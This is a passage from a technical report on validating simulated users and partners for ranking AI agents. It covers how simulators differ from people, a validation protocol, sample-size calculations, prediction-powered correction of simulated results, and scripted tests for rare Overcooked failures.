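Only eight differences between subjects were clear in the human data, and in all eight mathematics or algebra came out ahead of a humanities subject. Qwen 7B got the direction of seven right when it chose between options labelled A and B, but shuffling the subject names would get at least seven right 10% of the time. When it answered in words, it got only three right. Wang and Hu conclude that none of the models they tested can replace people in this kind of measurement.

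### Too cooperative, too articulate and too uniform

The same errors appear across these studies, despite their different tasks and models.

Simulated users are more cooperative than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 39% of simulated customers' turns and 20% of people's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found them in 49% of GPT-4o's turns and 15% of people's. Real customers complained about the agent, while simulated ones more often changed the subject or tried another approach. In PRISM-X, a language model scored users from 1 to 10 for flattery and excessive agreement. Simulated users averaged 3.4 and people averaged 1.2.

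When people in PRISM-X became more flattering, the assistants flattered them more in return, but when simulated users became more flattering, the assistants became less so. A test of which assistant flatters users least could therefore give misleading results with simulated users.

Models also give higher ratings than people do. GPT-5.1's rating of the τ-bench agent's human-likeness was 1.1 points higher, on a scale with no more than five options. This wouldn't change a ranking if the gap were the same for every agent, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues didn't compare agents.

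Simulated users are also too articulate. In SimulatorArena's tutoring task, real students averaged 16 words per message, while the plain simulated student averaged 90. Giving the simulated student a profile cut its average to 24. When GPT-4o played a τ-bench customer, only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tend to give names, email addresses and order numbers together, before the agent asks. An agent that is good at finding out what a vague customer wants therefore gets little credit for it, and could rank below one that only follows clear instructions well.

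Simulated users can keep their messages short. The simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* averaged 13 words per turn, about the same as people, but they may have followed their instructions more exactly. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the user alone for 62% of failures with people and 40% with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes may come from role-playing, because a real shopper doesn't have to remember a written list of somebody else's wishes.

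The third error is uniformity. In PRISM-X, messages from different simulated users resembled one another much more than messages from different people did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. Simulated users often chose general topics such as remote work or universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or immigration. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in four sets of conversations and found that a model can sound realistic to a language-model judge and still differ from people in how varied its vocabulary is. A uniform group of simulated users can't reveal that an assistant works well for most people but badly for a minority.

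Simulated users also tend to prefer the assistant listed first, a bias that people mostly lack. In PRISM-X, simulated users ranked the first assistant best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time, while people did so 24% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the averages. If a developer always listed the same assistant first, the bias could decide the ranking.

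Changing the simulated user's instructions has given mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, its calibration error fell for African American Vernacular English speakers and for participants in India and Kenya, but rose for Standard American English speakers and for Nigerians. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenya increased it by 8.6 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings. It made some of the simulated user's habits more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

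More capable models are not reliably better stand-ins for users either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between general ability and realism outside the GPT family. When Suh and colleagues enlarged their role-playing simulated user from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with it did not improve significantly, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulated user did improve the assistant.

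### The case for simulated users

The strongest argument for simulated users is their low cost. In SimulatorArena, a conversation with a human user cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents, while one with a profiled simulated user cost about 10 cents. A thousand conversations per assistant would cost about $100 instead of roughly $6,000, so developers can test every new version.

Simulated users can also make a comparison fairer. The people in SimulatorArena chose their own problems and topics, so the nine assistants didn't face the same tasks. In the later benchmark of 18 assistants with simulated users, every assistant worked on the same tasks with the same user profiles. Simulated studies are also easier to repeat years later than human studies, which would need similar participants. Researchers can save a simulated user's prompt and settings and run it again for as long as the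 model is available.

The tutoring results and PRISM-X both show that simulated users can rank assistants well on average even when they predict individual ratings poorly, at least when the assistants differ clearly. Proponents therefore don't need simulated users to predict each person's opinion. Even Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who document many of the errors, recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and then reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

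## How to validate a simulator before using it to rank agents

How closely a simulated partner's behavior resembles a person's doesn't determine how well it ranks agents, so checks of realism can't replace a comparison with a ranking from human trials.

### Realism and ranking in search engines

Zerhoudi (2026), in *SIMEVAL-IR*, measured this difference directly for search engines by testing four programs that imitate people clicking on search results. To measure realism, Zerhoudi trained a classifier to tell real search sessions from simulated ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it always told them apart. Each program then clicked through results from ten search systems, and its clicks were used to rank them. The reference ranking came from labels marking which documents are relevant to each query.

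| What the program's clicks depend on | AOL: classifier score | AOL: Kendall's tau | TREC: classifier score | TREC: Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and relevance | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| The same, but may stop once satisfied | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Position only | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.75 | −0.07 |
| Relevance, with deeper reading, in the style of a language model | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

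On the AOL search logs, the first and third programs were about equally easy to recognize as fake, yet one ranked the systems well and the other was useless. On the TREC sessions, the program that differed most from real users ranked the systems best.

Across both collections, the classifier score had a correlation of only 0.09 with ranking agreement. A simpler measure, the difference between real and simulated users in how far down the page they clicked, had a correlation of −0.43, and −0.75 on AOL alone. But the 48 data points used for these correlations come from four programs, each run six times on each collection. If each of the eight pairs of program and collection counts as one point, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in size to be significant, so the pooled −0.43 would not be significant.

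No searcher ever compared the ten systems, so the study also leaves open the most important question, which is whether any of the four simulators would predict which system people find more useful. Zerhoudi created the systems by mixing the correct relevance values with different amounts of noise, so they differed in only one quality. The three successful simulators took relevance into account, most likely from the same labels that defined the correct order. The study does show that a simulator must respond to whatever makes one system better than another.

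### Fidelity and ranking side by side

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones who had worked with AI agents on websites, games and documents. They gave each of six simulators three separate scores out of 100, for ranking agreement, similarity to real users as a population, and faithfulness to each user's goals, requirements and manner.

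| Simulated user | Ranking agreement | Population similarity | Individual faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile with Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a specially trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The rank correlations recalculated from this table are −0.06 between ranking agreement and population similarity, and 0.49 between ranking agreement and individual faithfulness. Six simulators are too few to establish either relationship, but a developer who chose by population similarity alone would not have chosen the simulator with the highest ranking agreement.

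The reference ranking comes from about 1,000 real sessions per agent, but a language model judged users' satisfaction from their messages. The same model judged the simulated users' messages, so any consistent mistakes it made could raise the agreement between the simulated and reference rankings.

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as approving broken work or forgetting its requirements, and tested whether existing evaluation methods detected them. Four earlier sets of measures each detected between zero and six of the faults. Their own set detected all ten, although designing both the faults and the measures gave them an advantage.

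Favouritism, where the simulated user excuses one agent's errors, shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but all four earlier sets missed it. When the researchers introduced it, the biased users usually scored as more realistic on their main measure of population behaviour, and the unbiased users did so in only 13% of comparisons. Human judges picked out the biased conversation from a pair with 53% accuracy, little better than chance. Only the ranking measure reliably separated biased from unbiased simulations, and it worked well only when most of the favoured agent's conversations were biased.

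Undamaged simulators can also obscure differences between agents. In one example, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images, and another delivered only text prompts for creating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### A protocol

A validation study therefore has to include a human ranking of several agents. The steps below are in order because early mistakes are hard to fix later.

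1. Name the decision and the human result that should settle it. "Which of these agents should we release to beginners, judged by average team score in their first five games?" is specific enough to test. So is "Which agent would most people choose to play with again?", but a simulator that answers one of these questions may fail on the other. The developer should also state how much loss from a wrong choice is acceptable, such as 5 points.

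2. Choose agents that cover the range a developer would seriously consider, including several close rivals. A weak baseline does no harm if the researchers also report the results without it.

3. Keep the simulator's training data and partners separate from those of the agents. If both learn from human records, it is better to divide the records by player than by game, so that one person's habits don't end up on both sides. Knott and colleagues saw what overlap can do. Agents that had trained with a mixture of clones and hand-built planners scored especially well in simulation, most likely because the test partners were also half clones and half planners.

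4. Recruit the people who will use the agent, with a fixed number at each skill level. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked its players to rate their experience with Overcooked from 1 to 5 before they started. Such answers allow a separate ranking for each level, provided that each level has enough people.

5. Randomize the order in which people meet the agents, and include several training runs of each method. The same study trained eight agents per method and drew one at random for each game, so no method depended on a single lucky run.

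6. Fix the analysis before collecting data. This includes the number of participants, the measure of agreement, the treatment of near-ties and the rules for excluding games. The plan should treat people, not games, as the independent units, and include the human data's reliability ceiling. Public registration, which the Hanabi Challenge requires, makes later changes visible.

7. Test the simulator on agents that nobody used to build or tune it. Researchers can adjust it until it ranks one group of agents correctly, freeze it, and then see how it ranks a second group. The second group should include at least one training method that is absent from the first, since a developer will want to use the simulator on new designs.

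8. Repeat the check when the agents or users change, since a simulator that worked for the old ones may fail for the new. A repeat can be smaller than the original trial if it concentrates on two or three agents that the simulator places close together.

The steps on close rivals and skill levels make a trial much more expensive, because small gaps and separate groups both require more people.

### How many people it takes to order two agents

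The number of participants depends on the gap that the trial should detect and on how much scores vary. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formulas. In a between-subjects trial, where each person plays with only one agent,

people per agent = (variance with agent A + variance with agent B) × (z₁ + z₂)² / gap².

In a within-subjects trial, where each person plays with both,

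people in total = variance of each person's difference × (z₁ + z₂)² / gap².

For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the square of their sum is about 7.85.

Suppose two Overcooked agents differ by 10 points, which is half a soup, and single games have a standard deviation of 40 points. The variance is then 1,600 for each agent. A between-subjects trial needs 3,200 × 7.85 / 100, or 252 people per agent and 504 in total.

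The number of people a within-subjects trial needs depends on why scores vary. Suppose half of the variance comes from differences in skill between players and half from luck in each game. Skill then has a standard deviation of about 28 points. It affects both of a person's scores equally, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one from the other. Only the luck in the two games remains, with a variance of 800 + 800 = 1,600, and the trial needs 126 people.

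| True gap | Between subjects, one game each | Within subjects, one game with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 126 people | 32 people |
| 10 points | 504 people | 126 people |
| 5 points | 2,010 people | 503 people |

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people. A trial in which 40 people play once with each agent can reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, which is nearly the value of one soup.

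Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found a similar advantage for paired comparisons in six sets of machine translation ratings. Comparing two systems on different sentences instead of the same ones increased the variance by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the data set. Pairing has drawbacks in a game, though, because people improve with practice and get tired, and playing with a bad partner may make the next one seem better. Randomizing the order keeps these effects from favouring one agent on average, but they still add noise.

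Playing more games per person reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With four games per agent instead of one, the variance due to luck falls to a quarter, and the trial to detect a 10-point gap needs only 32 people. This assumes that the true gap is the same for everyone, but in the 2021 Hanabi trial, some people scored far higher with one agent and some with the other. If the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial needs 63 people, and more games with the same people can't remove that variation.

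Ranking more agents also takes more people. Five agents make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten tests raises the number of people needed for a within-subjects design from 126 to about 213, each playing five games.

Comparisons between training methods have another source of error, the variation between runs of the same method. Suppose the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With eight runs per method, this variation alone gives the gap between two methods a standard error of 5 points. Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power requires a total standard error of about 3.6, so eight runs would be too few however many participants took part. The researchers would need at least 16 runs per method, and in practice more, because the players' results add noise. Variation between runs doesn't affect a developer who only wants to know which of two finished agents is better.

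### Correcting a simulation with a small human trial

A developer can combine many cheap simulated games with a few expensive human ones. If people and simulated partners do some of the same tasks, the simulation can make the human estimate more precise without replacing it. Statisticians have long used this technique, which they call control variates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related method for combining experimental data with the predictions of any machine-learning system. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight, λ, that determines how much the predictions count.

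Suppose a developer wants to compare two household helpers on a large pool of chores. Simulated residents do all the chores with both helpers. People do only n of them, chosen at random, which leaves N chores with simulated results alone. For each chore, the "gap" is the number of steps that helper A saves compared with helper B. The corrected estimate is

corrected gap = average human gap + λ × (average simulated gap on the N other chores − average simulated gap on the n shared chores).

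The best weight is

λ = covariance of human and simulated gaps / ((1 + n/N) × variance of simulated gaps).

With r for the correlation between the human and simulated gaps across chores, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(variance of human gaps / n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N)).

Suppose people do 100 chores, and the simulation covers those and another 2,000. Helper A saves people an average of 12 more steps than helper B, with a standard deviation of 50 across chores. In simulation, A's average lead is 20 steps on the shared chores and 15 on the others, with a standard deviation of 60. Across the shared chores, the correlation between A's lead with people and its lead in simulation is 0.6.

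The shared chores apparently happened to suit helper A, so the human average of 12 is probably a little too high as well. The covariance is 0.6 × 50 × 60 = 1,800, and λ is 1,800 / (1.05 × 3,600) = 0.48. The corrected gap is 12 + 0.48 × (15 − 20), or about 9.6 steps.

| Estimate | Helper A's lead in steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12.0 | 2.2 to 21.8 |
| Simulation only, 2,000 chores | 15.0 | 12.4 to 17.6 |
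| Corrected | 9.6 | 1.7 to 17.6 |

The corrected interval is about as narrow as one from human trials alone with 152 chores. The interval from simulation alone is much narrower, but it describes how the helpers perform with simulated residents. Running more simulations would narrow it further without bringing it closer to the true result with people. In the translation data, Gao and colleagues found that 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true human difference about 30% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

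The correction works even if the simulator is biased. If the simulator overstated helper A's lead by 30 steps on every chore, both simulated averages would rise by 30 and the difference between them would stay the same. The correction could also help if the simulated gaps were negatively correlated with the human ones, because λ would then be negative.

How much human data a simulator saves depends on how closely its chore-by-chore differences between two helpers correlate with those in human trials. Chen and colleagues show that when the simulation is very large, the need for human data falls by about r², so a correlation of 0.6 saves 36% and 0.3 saves only 9%. A simulator can therefore rank agents almost perfectly on average and still save little human effort, if it doesn't predict on which chores one helper does better than the other. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic translation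 scores that saved the most work were often not the ones that agreed best with people on the overall ranking of systems.

Robotics researchers already use this approach. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, paired each real trial with a simulated one that had the same objects in the same places. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. In another case, the simulator differed so much from reality that it gave no benefit.

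Games with human partners also need a similar way to link each human result to a simulated one. In Hanabi, the link could be the order of the deck, since people and simulated partners can play the same deal. A standard Overcooked kitchen always starts the same way, so a particular human game can't be matched to particular simulated games. Researchers could vary the floor plan or starting positions, or build a separate simulated partner for each participant from records of that person's earlier games.

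The method rests on several assumptions:

- The chores that people do are a random sample of the whole pool. If people get only the easy ones, the correction can point in the wrong direction.
- The simulator is finished before the human trial and hasn't learned from its results.
- The chores are independent. If each person does ten of them, the calculation should treat the person as the unit, or the interval will be too narrow.
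- The participants resemble the intended users, since the correction removes the simulator's bias but not the sample's.

The human sample must also be large enough to estimate λ. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, in small samples, the corrected intervals do not always improve on those from human data alone, although *PPI++* describes them as always doing so. For data that follow a bell curve, the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 with 100 chores and 0.24 with 20, so a weak simulator can make a small trial less precise.

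Using the same human results to choose λ and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the data, choosing λ on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 chores.

For small trials, Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead of the usual normal approximation, which can produce too many false positives. The basic version repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen human gaps, as if the two helpers had swapped names, and counts how often the new average is as large as the real one. It assumes that the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average.

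### Test situations for rare failures

Rare failures are hard to detect from average scores, even when the scores come from people. Suppose an agent freezes whenever someone leaves several plates on the counter. If this happens in 2% of games and lowers the score by 100 points each time, the average falls by 2 points. By the earlier calculation, a within-subjects trial would need about 3,100 people to detect that difference. The problem also has a 45% chance of never occurring in 40 games.

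The short scenes that Knott and colleagues wrote for Overcooked test such failures directly. The researchers began by listing unusual states of the kitchen and unusual things that a partner might do. They turned each into a starting position where the right response was obvious, and set a time limit for it. They then watched trained agents and played with them, behaving oddly on purpose, to find more weaknesses. The final list had ten situations of three types:

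- Unusual kitchens, such as a finished soup left on a counter, or an agent that is holding the wrong object. The right response hardly depends on the partner.
- Awkward partners, such as one who blocks the onion dispenser when there is an onion within reach on a counter.
- Partners whom the agent can understand only by remembering what they did before, such as one who moves at random.

Each situation had several versions with the players and objects in different places, because a trained agent can pass in one position and fail in another. The score was the share of successes over 50 runs. To check the tests themselves, the researchers ran a hand-built planner that they expected to act sensibly. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchens, 95% of those with awkward partners and 75% of those that require memory, more than any trained agent. The trained agents therefore failed because of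 their own flaws, not because the tests were impossible.

The partner in a scene can follow a simple script, such as blocking a dispenser or moving at random, because each scene needs only one kind of behaviour from it and the right response to that behaviour is clear. This avoids most of the difficulty of imitating people, but it limits what the scenes can measure, because Knott and colleagues discarded situations with more than one reasonable response. For example, if neither cook is holding anything and the soup needs both an onion and a dish, either cook could fetch either one, and the right choice depends on the partner's habits. Agents with different conventions would differ most in these situations.

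The scenes work better as a minimum standard than as another ranking. A developer could rank agents by corrected human-team score and reject any that fail a scene with serious consequences, such as one where the agent keeps blocking a person's way. Recordings from the human trial can supply new scenes and show how often people cause each problem. Keeping some scenes secret would prevent developers from training agents to pass them. Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect result covers only the failures that someone thought to include.
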